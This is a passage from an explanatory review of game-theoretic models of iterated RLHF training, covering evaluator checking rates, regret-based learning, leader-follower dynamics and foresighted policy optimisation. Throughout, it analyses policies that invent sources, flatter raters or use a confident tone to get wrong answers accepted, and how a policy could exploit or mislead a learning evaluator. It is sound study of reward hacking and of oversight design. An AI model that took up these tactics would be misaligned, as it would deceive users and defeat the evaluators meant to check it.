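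This predicts that, in the training loop, the rate of each tactic will cycle around a stable average. But users would get only the policy that developers happened to release, which in this example could invent sources in 8 percent of its answers or in 50 percent.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when no equilibrium uses every action, the unused actions die out and play keeps circling among the others. Play converges completely only if the sole equilibrium is pure, with each side always doing the same thing. Learning can therefore eliminate good behavior as well as bad tactics, if they are losing choices at equilibrium. In the previous section's game with flattery, honesty always earned less than flattery, so under these learning rules honest answers would vanish while flattery and invented sources kept rotating.

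The theorem also assumes that payoffs never change, whereas developers revise their rubrics and live users may behave differently at weekends. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies payoffs that vary in a repeating pattern around a fixed equilibrium. Play still recurs, but even in very simple cases the average strategies can fail to converge to the equilibrium. The average payoffs do converge, at least in two-player games with finitely many actions. If the payoffs follow no repeating pattern, or the equilibrium moves, recurrence can fail too. A stable overall rate is therefore a safer prediction for a fixed group of raters than for live users.

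### Averaging, penalties and optimism

Several changes can make play, or at least something about it, settle. The table gives the distance from equilibrium in the xy game after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting at distance 1.

| Updates | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 |
| Sides take turns | about 1 |
| Quadratic penalty on one side | about 0.6 |
| Quadratic penalty on both sides | 0.22 |
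| Optimistic steps | 0.61 |

The table omits averaging because it doesn't change the updates. To average, developers could serve a random mix of all past policies instead of the newest one. Bai and colleagues came close to this when they deployed several snapshots at once, although their aim was to get more varied data. Averaging the weights of several networks is different, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals. When learning happens in separate steps rather than continuous time, the usual no-regret guarantee also requires the steps to shrink as learning proceeds.

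The quadratic penalty subtracts 0.1x² from the payoff of the side that chooses x, and 0.1y² from that of the other side. Its gradient pulls each side towards zero in proportion to its current value, with a coefficient of 0.2. Each step now multiplies the distance from zero by √(0.98² + 0.1²), or about 0.985, which leaves about 22% of the starting distance after 100 steps. The penalty acts like friction on the spring. Penalizing only one side still makes both converge, but more slowly.

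The KL penalty in RLHF provides the same kind of friction, since it is part of the payoff and applies at every step. This is consistent with the recurrence theorem. The theorem's learners also have a regulariser, h, but it enters only once and is set against a payoff total that keeps growing, so its influence fades.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) proves that changing the rewards can turn recurrence into convergence, at the price of a slightly modified equilibrium. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) gives a rate for games in which both players have a KL penalty. Let V be the sum of the two players' KL divergences from the penalised equilibrium, τ the strength of the penalty and α the step size. After each update,

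new V ≤ (1 − ατ)V + 4α²

The penalty shrinks V by a fixed proportion, while the last term allows for overshoot. If the steps shrink at the right rate, V after n steps is at most 16/(τ²(n + 1)), so halving the penalty quadruples this bound. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) also gives a guarantee for the final strategy instead of the average, and leaves its application to aligning language models for future work.

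The penalty moves the equilibrium, so researchers have looked for ways to undo the shift. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes methods that perform well at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. These methods penalise divergence from a "magnet" strategy, which plays the same role as the reference policy in RLHF. Convergence to the original equilibrium is restored if the magnet slowly follows the current strategy or the penalty gradually weakens. Developers who start each round from the previous policy and measure KL divergence from it also move the magnet, but in larger jumps.

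*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) treats RLHF's KL penalty as a regulariser of this kind and gives one to every player. In ordinary RLHF, only the policy has one, and in the inspection game that changes what the penalty achieves. Suppose that the reference policy invents sources in 1 percent of its answers. The policy's gain from using more of the tactic becomes

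1 − 3c − τ · [log-odds of t − log-odds of 0.01]

The evaluator's condition is still 4t − 1 = 0, so the equilibrium tactic rate remains a quarter. Like the harsher punishment in the previous section, the penalty lowers the checking rate instead, from 33 to 22 percent at τ = 0.1. The tactic rate falls below a quarter only once τ exceeds about 0.29. The evaluator then stops checking, and the tactic rate depends only on the penalty. At τ = 0.5, the policy invents sources in 7 percent of its answers.

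In both cases, small updates now bring play to the equilibrium, with swings that shrink over time, and the tactic's rate should settle above zero. No finite KL penalty of this kind brings the rate to zero, because the ideal optimiser multiplies every reference probability by a positive number, so the penalised policy still sometimes uses any tactic that the reference policy sometimes uses.

Optimistic updates don't change the equilibrium. Each side steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous gradient, which assumes the gradient will keep changing as it just did. This turns the outward spiral in the xy game into an inward one, and in the inspection game the tactic rate would settle at a quarter. Standard RLHF algorithms don't extrapolate like this.

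The title of *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) implies that play itself won't settle quickly if learners keep a long record of the past. Pooled data are such a record, so pooling may help the averages settle but keep play itself from settling quickly. This too is an inference, because a store of judgments differs from a running total of payoffs.

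### One side moves slowly

It can also help if the two sides adapt at different speeds. Suppose the policy still trains to its best response each round, but the evaluator changes its checking rate only slightly, in proportion to its gain 4t − 1. When the checking rate is below a third, the policy always invents sources and the rate rises by three small units. When it is above a third, the policy is honest and the rate falls by one unit. The checking rate ends up staying near a third, while the policy keeps switching and invents sources in about one round in four. The evaluator's average loss is close to 1, compared with 2.5 when both sides move all the way to their best response each round.

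When the evaluator adapts faster than the policy instead, the tactic rate stays around a quarter and the evaluator keeps switching. This is closer to the setting of Gauthier and colleagues, who assume that the reward model adapts fully to each policy. In both cases only the slower side settles, unless the faster side's best response changes smoothly instead of jumping, in which case both settle. A KL penalty ensures that the policy's best response changes smoothly.

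### When repeated retraining converges

A separate line of research drops the second player and treats the policy as part of the environment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), on which the bank then retrains. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

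Three numbers determine whether retraining reaches such a model:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the loss gradient changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the minimum curvature of its bowl.

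Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Suppose that two versions of the model differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the loss gradient by at most εβ. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. When that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last, and the changes shrink toward zero. The condition is tight. If any of the assumptions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case in which retraining never converges.

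One of their examples behaves like the inspection game with latest-round data. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so no prediction is stable. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining on the latest outcome gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Retraining on the average of all outcomes gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. These predictions approach 1/2, but the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1. Similarly, a policy's behavior may still be switching when its reward model has nearly stopped changing.

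A stable model is not always the best one. In another example, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and retraining changes the forecast parameter from θ to μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and converges to about 0.267. But θ = 0.4 has a lower loss, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin easier to predict. By analogy, a reward model chosen for its accuracy after the policy responds could steer the policy towards answers whose ratings are easy to predict, which may not be good.

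Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study how retraining on older data affects convergence. They measure sensitivity through a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This gives a similar ratio, which must stay below 1 to guarantee convergence when retraining uses only the latest data. Averaging the two newest rounds raises the limit to about 1.155, under a slightly stronger assumption about sensitivity. In a simulation of credit scoring, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused. Longer windows reduced this change further, but by less each time, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the window.

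They also prove that retraining on a mixture of past rounds has exactly the same stable points as retraining on the latest one. So pooling can't remove a tactic from a stable point, though it can affect whether the loop settles and how quickly. The gain in speed is limited because, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a shrinkage factor below half of εβ/γ.

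In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply this framework to iterated RLHF. They argue that the mapping from reward model to the policy's answers is generally not ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the optimal policy. Fast convergence is therefore not guaranteed, though developers could try to get closer to meeting the conditions that would guarantee it.

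A weak KL penalty can make a policy very sensitive to small changes in reward. When a policy chooses between two answers, a change in their reward difference shifts the log-odds at the exact solution by that change divided by τ, the penalty's weight. The probability of either answer can therefore change by up to 1/(4τ) per unit of reward. Wolf and colleagues set τ to 0.0001, which makes this limit 2,500. At the exact solution, a change of 0.001 in the reward difference would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Their policies trained for a limited number of steps and probably stayed well short of that solution, so early stopping may have provided some of the stability that the penalty didn't. A larger τ reduces the sensitivity directly, but it also weakens useful changes to the policy.

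If the condition holds, rotation stops and behavior settles wherever the stable reward model leads it. Wolf and colleagues describe a stable reward model as one that the policy no longer overoptimises. This is true of the model's errors about what raters like, at least on the answers the policy produces. Rambling that raters dislike could then become rare or disappear, but flattery that they like would remain. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to several models that influence each other's data, and its condition for a single model matches Perdomo and colleagues'.

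### Which assumptions fail for large networks

Strong convexity in the parameters fails for large networks. Khorsandi and colleagues' guarantee requires it only in the predictions, which is much easier to satisfy. The Bradley-Terry loss still makes this difficult because its curvature approaches zero as the gap between two answers' rewards grows. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer, so it is 0.25 when the rewards are equal but 0.045 when they differ by 3. The guarantee is therefore weakest for very confident reward models.

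The results on games also assume that a player can change the probability of one action without affecting the others, except to keep the total at one. But a network shares its parameters across all its answers, so training it to stop inventing web addresses could also make it invent fewer quotations. The volume argument behind recurrence no longer applies to changes in the parameters, and the spillover could damp the cycle or enlarge it.

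Practice also differs from the theory because training uses a finite number of sampled answers. In the theory, an extremely rare tactic still has an exact probability and can become more common again when the evaluator penalizes it less. In training, if no sampled answer contains the tactic, nothing reinforces it directly, and it may stay absent long after it would have started earning reward again. A KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the tactic near a minimum rate set by the reference policy. Restarting each round from the reference policy also restores whatever tactics that policy had.

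The recurrence theorem sets no limit on how long play takes to return. In a game with two actions per player, a cycle is short enough to observe. But a language model has an enormous number of possible tactics, so play could take far longer to return than any training project lasts. Bai and colleagues retrained weekly for about five weeks. Over so few rounds, even play that fit the theorem exactly could look like a succession of new tactics.

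## Who gains when one side learns more slowly?

In the inspection game, learning slowly helped the evaluator, even though the policy could change tactics while the evaluator was still responding to old ones. The evaluator lost about 1 per answer, compared with 2.5 when it refitted fully to each new round. The policy earned less against the slow evaluator, about 2 whether it invented a source or answered honestly. Against the refitted one, it averaged 2.5 by alternating between 3 for an unchecked invented source and 2 for an honest answer.

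Speed also affects which side can act as the leader, and leading can be worth more than the equilibrium.

### How the slower side becomes the leader

Zrnic and colleagues model an organisation that scores people and a population that adapts to the scores. They argue that which side leads depends on how often each updates relative to the other. If one side updates hundreds of times between the other's updates, it has time to get close to its best response, so the slower side's results depend almost entirely on that response. The slower side therefore does best by anticipating that response when it chooses its action, as a Stackelberg leader would.

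The people being scored can be the slower side. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have taken advantage of a pricing algorithm that reacts quickly to a shortage of cars. They logged off together, waited for fares to surge, and logged back on.

The side that learns more slowly can lead, but only if it takes the other side's response into account. When the population leads, Zrnic and colleagues assume that people learn which action works best once the organisation has reacted to it. People who looked only at the current scoring rule would not lead, even if they learned slowly.

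### What leading is worth

In the inspection game, an evaluator that leads can commit to checking slightly more than a third of answers, whatever the checks find. Inventing a source then earns the policy slightly less than 2 on average, so the policy stops doing it. The evaluator still loses about 1/3 per answer, all of it from the checking itself.

A policy that leads against a fast evaluator can invent sources in slightly less than a quarter of its answers. At that rate, the evaluator does slightly better by skipping the checks than by making them, so it never checks. The policy earns 3 on about a quarter of its answers and 2 on the rest, for an average of about 2.25 per answer.

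| | Tactic rate | Checking rate | Policy earns | Evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator leads | 0 | just over 1/3 | 2 | about 1/3 |
| Policy leads | just under 1/4 | 0 | about 2.25 | about 1 |

Each side gains by leading, and the other side loses almost nothing compared with the equilibrium. But users notice the difference, because invented sources get through in almost a quarter of answers when the policy leads, compared with a sixth at equilibrium.

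In other games, an evaluator can do better by following. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which an organisation predicts an outcome from one feature, and people can inflate that feature by up to B units to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose B = 2 and the true coefficient is 1. If people inflate the feature by μ, the best-fitting coefficient falls to 1/(1 + μ²), so their prediction rises by μ/(1 + μ²). This rise is largest at μ = 1, so people who lead inflate by 1 unit and gain 0.5. People who follow take the coefficient as given and inflate by the full 2 units. The organisation expects this and lowers the coefficient to 0.2, so they gain only 0.4. The organisation's extra prediction loss is 0.25 when people lead and 0.4 when it leads, so both sides prefer the people to lead.

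### Refitting old data is not leading

The slow evaluator in the previous section lost three times as much as one that leads, because it kept lowering its checking rate until the policy resumed the tactic. Honest answers made checking look wasteful, even though the checks kept the answers honest.

To lead, the evaluator would have to compare its losses at different checking rates after the policy has adapted to each one. If it checks a share c of answers, its loss is 4 − 3c for c below a third, where the policy always invents sources, and c for c above a third. Checking 30 percent of answers gives a loss of 3.1, checking 35 percent gives 0.35, and checking 40 percent gives 0.4. After a few such trials, the evaluator would learn to keep its checking rate just above a third.

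Checking at a rate just above the threshold is risky. If an unchecked invented source actually earned the policy 3.2 instead of 3, the threshold would be 37.5 percent, and an evaluator that checked 34 percent of answers would lose about 3 per answer. Checking 40 percent would be safe in both cases, and the evaluator would still lose less than half of what it loses at equilibrium. The commitment also works only against the tactic the checks detect. In the earlier version of the game with flattery, a policy facing this checking rate would flatter in every answer.

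Commitment also works when the policy has a KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 and the previous section's reference policy, which invents sources in 1 percent of answers, the evaluator minimises its loss by committing to a checking rate of about 33 percent. After the policy adapts, it invents sources in about 1.1 percent of answers, and the evaluator loses 0.36. At the penalised equilibrium, the checking rate is 11 percentage points lower and the policy invents sources in a quarter of answers.

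Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow organisation can find its best commitment by trial when its loss after people adapt is convex. The organisation deploys a model with a small random change, waits for people to adapt, and measures its loss. It then moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction to that change, in proportion to the loss. Over many trials, these moves follow the downward slope of the loss.

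The guarantee is practical only when there are few parameters. The average excess loss after T trials shrinks like √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters, so the number of trials needed to reach a given accuracy grows with d². The simulations used data with one or two features and ran for 50,000 trials, each with 100 or 200 updates by the faster side. In feedback training, each trial would mean training a policy until it has adapted. A developer could tune an audit rate this way, but not the billions of weights in a reward model.

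### What an optimiser can earn from a learner

If the slow side doesn't lead, how much can its opponent gain at its expense? *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a learner and an optimiser that knows how the learner learns. The paper compares the optimiser's average payoff with its Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by committing to one mixed strategy while the learner best responds. In the inspection game, this value is 2.25 for the policy and −1/3 for the evaluator.

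A learner's regret is its total shortfall against the best single action in hindsight, and a no-regret learner's average regret approaches zero. Neither kind of full refitting in the previous section is no-regret, because both lost more than the 1 per answer that an evaluator would have lost by always checking. A no-regret evaluator would lose at most about 1 per answer in the long run, even against a policy that knew its learning rule.

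Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The optimiser plays its best commitment, changed slightly so that the desired response is strictly better for the learner than any other. Each round in which the learner responds differently then adds at least a fixed amount to its regret, so a no-regret learner can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, which is one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

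The optimiser can't get more than its Stackelberg value in three cases:

- **Constant-sum games.** The payoffs always add up to the same number. The learner's guarantee gives it at least what it could get by best responding to the optimiser's average strategy, and the optimiser gets the rest.
- **No-swap-regret learners.** Such a learner couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it had used it. For example, it wouldn't have gained by playing B in every round in which it played A. Group the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, that action is almost a best response to the optimiser's average strategy in those rounds, so the optimiser earns at most its Stackelberg value there.
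- **Learners with two actions.** The only swap that ordinary regret doesn't already cover is exchanging the two actions. The gain from that exchange equals the gain from always playing one action plus the gain from always playing the other. If neither of those gains is large, the exchange can't be either.

The evaluator in the inspection game has two actions, so if it is a no-regret learner, a policy can't average more than 2.25 against it in the long run. This limit holds even if the policy plans thousands of rounds ahead. If the evaluator isn't a no-regret learner, a policy can exceed the limit without planning, as when it earned 2.5 against the evaluator that refitted to the latest round.

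Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, ask whether two no-swap-regret learners should both keep learning. In almost every game without a pure equilibrium, at least one of them would do significantly better by switching to its best commitment. In the inspection game, two such learners would average the equilibrium payoffs, and either would gain by committing instead.

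### How a long memory can be exploited

With three or more actions, a learner can have no regret and still let the optimiser earn more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. The multiplicative weights rule from the previous section is mean-based.

Their example has the payoffs below, with the optimiser's listed first. The 0.02 in the learner's payoffs stands for a small bonus that they define in terms of the learning rule.

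| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom. But if the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimiser −2. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

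Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −240 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | |

During the first half, Left gains a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the optimiser switches, Left loses its lead within ten rounds. Mid is now the best response, but making up its deficit takes the whole second half. The learner plays Right in the meantime, and the optimiser earns 2 per round for about 490 rounds, an average of 0.98 per round overall.

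The learner earns about 0 in total, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more, so it has essentially no regret. But it does have swap regret, because playing Mid whenever it played Right would have earned it about 490.

An evaluator trained on pooled data could have a similar weakness. If Mid were a resource-intensive check, it would look wasteful after a long period of finding nothing. If the policy then began using the tactic that Mid detects, the old data could outweigh the new evidence for just as long. Giving more weight to recent data would shorten the delay, but relying only on the latest round let the policy earn 2.5 in the inspection game.

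Brown and colleagues calculate the most that an optimiser could earn against the most exploitable no-regret learner in a given game. They also find games in which no mean-based learner lets the optimiser earn that much. How much the optimiser can earn therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

### Persuading a rater who learns

Neither side in these games has private information about the task, but a policy's outputs can depend on information that a rater lacks, such as whether a claimed source appeared in the policy's search results. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) analyses this situation as persuasion, in which a sender who observes the truth chooses what signals to send to a receiver.

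Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are right, and its training score is the share of answers a rater accepts. The rater gains 1 by accepting a right answer and loses 1 by accepting a wrong one. The policy can use a confident tone for all its right answers and three in seven of its wrong ones. Half of its confident answers are then right, so the rater does equally well by accepting or rejecting them. If the rater accepts when the two choices are equally good, the policy gets 60 percent of its answers accepted, which is its Stackelberg value in this game.

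If the rater is still learning, the sender's payoff can be above or below this value. Lin and Chen prove that against a no-regret receiver, the sender can secure at least its Stackelberg value minus an amount proportional to √δ, where δ is the receiver's average regret. Against a no-swap-regret receiver, the sender can exceed that value by at most an amount proportional to the receiver's average swap regret. Both results assume that the receiver treats each signal as a separate learning problem.

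The square root matters because a small average shortfall can come from rare, larger mistakes. A rater who falls short by 0.01 on average might make one decision in ten that is 0.1 worse than the best, and each such decision could deprive the policy of an acceptance. In the example, a rater with this shortfall can lower the policy's acceptance rate to 46 percent but can't raise it above 61 percent. Imperfect learning by the rater can therefore hurt the policy much more than it helps.

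A sender can still exploit a mean-based receiver. In Lin and Chen's adaptation of the three-action example, the sender uses signal 1 only in state A for the first half of the game, and then only in state B. During the second half, the receiver has still seen signal 1 more often in A than in B, so it responds with Right instead of Mid. This earns the sender 2 in about a quarter of all rounds, or 1/2 per round on average, although its Stackelberg value is 0. According to their payoff table, the sender would lose as much from signal 2 in the second half as it gains from signal 1, but it can avoid that loss by using a new, third signal in state A.

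Avoiding swap regret doesn't always protect a learner with private information, such as a rater whose tolerance for errors the policy can't observe. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that such games require a stronger guarantee. Even where no-swap-regret learning is enough, the optimiser's payoff can take a long time to fall to its Stackelberg value, so the optimiser could keep an advantage throughout a short training run.

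### How hard is it to find the best plan?

The plan in the three-action example is simple, but the best plan for an arbitrary game is hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe the task as steering the learner's running totals and leave open how to compute the best route. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, any such algorithm must fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round on some games, even if it is designed for one known learner. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had shown this for multiplicative weights, and the new proof covers a much broader class of mean-based learners.

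The proof builds games around the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. The optimiser first "activates" a point and then "harvests" it for reward. If it activates two connected points, the learner starts to prefer an alarm action, which gives the optimiser no reward. Any plan that got close to the maximum reward would therefore identify a large set of unconnected points.

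This is a worst-case result about specially constructed games that get larger as the number of rounds grows. It doesn't rule out good plans in ordinary games or simple plans that earn more than the Stackelberg value. Zero-sum games are much easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in these games, an optimiser that best responds in each round falls short of the best possible plan by at most the learner's total regret. Planning ahead therefore adds little against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game.

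The optimiser also needs information. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimiser that knows its own payoffs but not the learner's. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever strategy the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimiser below its Stackelberg value in one of the games. The optimiser can succeed if it knows more about the learning rule, for example if the learner has two actions and improves its own payoff at every step. The optimiser may also need a lot of time. Brown and colleagues describe a family of games in which it can find its best commitment quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but against a mean-based learner the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions the optimiser has.

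An optimiser that faces several learners can lose even the basic guarantee. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 when they coordinate. They can coordinate in two ways, one of which gives the optimiser 1 and the other 0. If they begin with the second, neither ever has a reason to change, and the optimiser keeps earning 0. A policy scored by two reward models that are retrained to agree with each other could be in a similar position.

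### Who is the optimiser in feedback training?

An ordinary policy doesn't plan in the way these results require, because its training ignores how the policy affects later evaluators (see the next section). To keep earning 2.25 in the inspection game, a policy would have to keep inventing sources just under a quarter of the time after checks had stopped. But without checks, each additional invented source earns 3 instead of 2, so training makes the tactic more common. The evaluator then starts checking again, and the policy loses its advantage.

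In Deng and colleagues' three-action game, an optimiser that best responds in each round does much worse than one that plans. Against a learner using multiplicative weights, the best-responding optimiser plays Bottom from the start, because Bottom is better whenever the learner might play Right. The learner soon settles on Mid, and the optimiser earns about −2 per round, compared with nearly 1 for the optimiser that plans.

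A policy can exploit an evaluator without planning to if the evaluator stays fixed while the policy trains. This is how overoptimisation happens within a round, and how the policy earned 2.5 against latest-round refitting. Exploiting the evaluator's learning rule over many rounds would require something that compares long-run results, such as a training objective that spans several evaluator updates.

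The developer is a more plausible optimiser. Developers write the policy's training objective and choose its learning algorithm, so they have much of the information that Zhang and colleagues' optimiser lacks. They can also run trial trainings with different audit rates and keep a rate that works, even when the audits stop finding anything. If the policy behaves like a no-regret learner, Deng and colleagues' theorem implies that a developer can get close to the evaluator's Stackelberg value, a loss of about 1/3 in the inspection game. No general theorem guarantees that a large network trained by gradient steps behaves this way.

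If the policy learns by multiplicative weights, a developer can't reduce the average checking rate by checking every answer at first and then relaxing. The log-odds of the tactic fall twice as fast when the evaluator checks every answer as they rise when it checks none, so one period of full checking offsets two periods without checks, and the average rate is again a third. This agrees with the theorem that an optimiser can't beat its Stackelberg value against a learner with two actions. A language model has many more actions, so a varying schedule might do better, but the hardness result suggests that finding the best one could be impractical.

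Such schedules depend on the policy keeping habits from earlier rounds. If developers restart each round from the reference policy, the policy loses those habits, and the result depends only on the current evaluator.

The developer's advantage also depends on the policy not planning ahead. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the payoffs can mislead a leader who is still learning. Suppose a policy invented sources in every answer whenever the evaluator checked at all, and in just under a quarter of answers when it didn't. An evaluator trying different checking rates would lose at least 1 with any checking and slightly less than 1 with none, so it would learn not to check. The policy would then earn 2.25 instead of 2. But while the evaluator was still trying different rates, the policy would have to accept low scores that ordinary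 gradient training would push it to avoid.

Slower learning by the evaluator can protect against this kind of manipulation. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers agents who value future payoffs, but less than immediate ones. If the evaluator reacts only slightly to any one response, misleading it lowers the agent's payoff now and raises it only much later. A sufficiently impatient agent then does better by choosing something close to its immediate best response, which gives the evaluator reliable information about how the agent behaves at each checking rate.

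## What follows if the policy ignores its effect on the next evaluator?

Ordinary policy training treats the current reward model as permanent, although the policy's answers will become training data for the next one. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring this effect can make repeated retraining fail. They derive the part of the gradient that ordinary training leaves out, propose three ways to add it back, and train policies with two of them.

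### The missing part of the gradient

They start from the two-level problem with the policy as leader. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. The policy should

maximise F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ)

J is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's average error on that policy's answers. A small change in θ affects F in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

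dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, combines the policy's effect on the retrained reward model with that model's effect on the policy's average score.

For example, suppose raters give 200-word answers 2 points and 900-word answers 0 points, and the reward model scores every answer at w points per hundred words. If the policy writes only 200-word answers, the best fit is w = 1, so a 900-word answer would score 9. With w held fixed, lengthening 1 percent of the answers to 900 words raises the average score from 2 to 2.07. But retraining the reward model on the new mixture lowers w to 0.83, and the average score falls to 1.72. Because the ordinary gradient omits this drop in w, it moves the policy toward 900-word answers when the full gradient would move it away.

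Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term using influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function measures how far a model's best-fitting parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on that example, and H is the curvature of the total loss. The parameters move further if the error gradient is steep, and less if the rest of the data already constrain them tightly. In the worked example, a 900-word answer has an influence of about −20 on w, so giving it an extra 1 percent of weight lowers w by about 0.2.

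A policy that took retraining into account could then train in the usual way, but on a different reward:

effective reward = score + ḡ · influence

The vector ḡ is the average gradient of the score with respect to φ over the policy's own answers. Changing the reward model in this direction raises the policy's average score fastest. In the example, ḡ is 2, the average length in hundreds of words. The 900-word answer therefore has an effective reward of about −31 instead of 9. The 200-word answer keeps its reward of 2 because the reward model already scores it correctly, so training on it doesn't change the reward model.

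### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues expect a failure they call "alignment collapse". In this failure, the policy moves to answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers.

They prove a simple version in which each answer is a list of features and the reward model is a weighted sum of them. The policy's exact best response is then a single answer whose features are proportional to the weights. Retraining on that answer multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the ratios between weights never change. If the first reward model gave compliments a tenth of the weight it gave accuracy, every later one would too. Under mild conditions, the policy also settles past the best answer it could have reached in that fixed direction. The proof needs a policy that gives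 only one answer per round, because varied answers would provide evidence about each feature separately.

In a simulation of this kind, answers had 50 features, only three of which affected true quality. The ordinary policy used the 47 irrelevant features more and more, and true quality fell. A policy with a version of the steering term ended close to the best possible answer.

The main simulation used ten dimensions and a small neural network as the reward model. True quality peaked at a known location, with a maximum of 10. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and then the reward model trained on the 50 most recent answers, five of them new. The ordinary policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy converged close to it. The results were similar across five random seeds.

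Two further tests show that the ordinary policy can avoid collapse without foresight. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping the small network but training it on every answer collected so far also worked, and brought the ordinary policy near the peak. Storing only the latest 500 answers, or 100 iterations' worth, did not reliably help. Collapse was therefore most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality and had forgotten most of its past data. A developer who can use a larger reward model or pooled data may not need the correction. In other experiments, described in the next section, ordinary retraining narrowed the gap between score and quality.

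### Three forms of the correction

The proposed remedy is foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds a correction, multiplied by a strength γ, to each answer's score during policy training. The table gives the correction for a reward model trained with squared error to predict ratings of single answers. In the table, r is the answer's score, U is its true utility, and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters.

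| Form | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ḡ · influence | The inverse of H, and U |
| Relaxed | −(r − U)‖∇r‖² | U for each answer |
| Lookahead | current r − previous r | Two successive reward models |

The exact form is impractical for large networks because H has a row and a column for every parameter. The relaxed form replaces H with the identity matrix, ḡ with the gradient for the answer in question, and the fully retrained reward model with the current one. It measures how much a training step on an answer would change that answer's score.

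The lookahead form estimates this change without U. Training the reward model on an answer with one step of size η changes the answer's score by about −η(r − U)‖∇r‖², which is the relaxed correction times η. If the last retraining lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating that answer and may still be. This is an approximation because the policy's answers are usually new ones that the reward model has not trained on.

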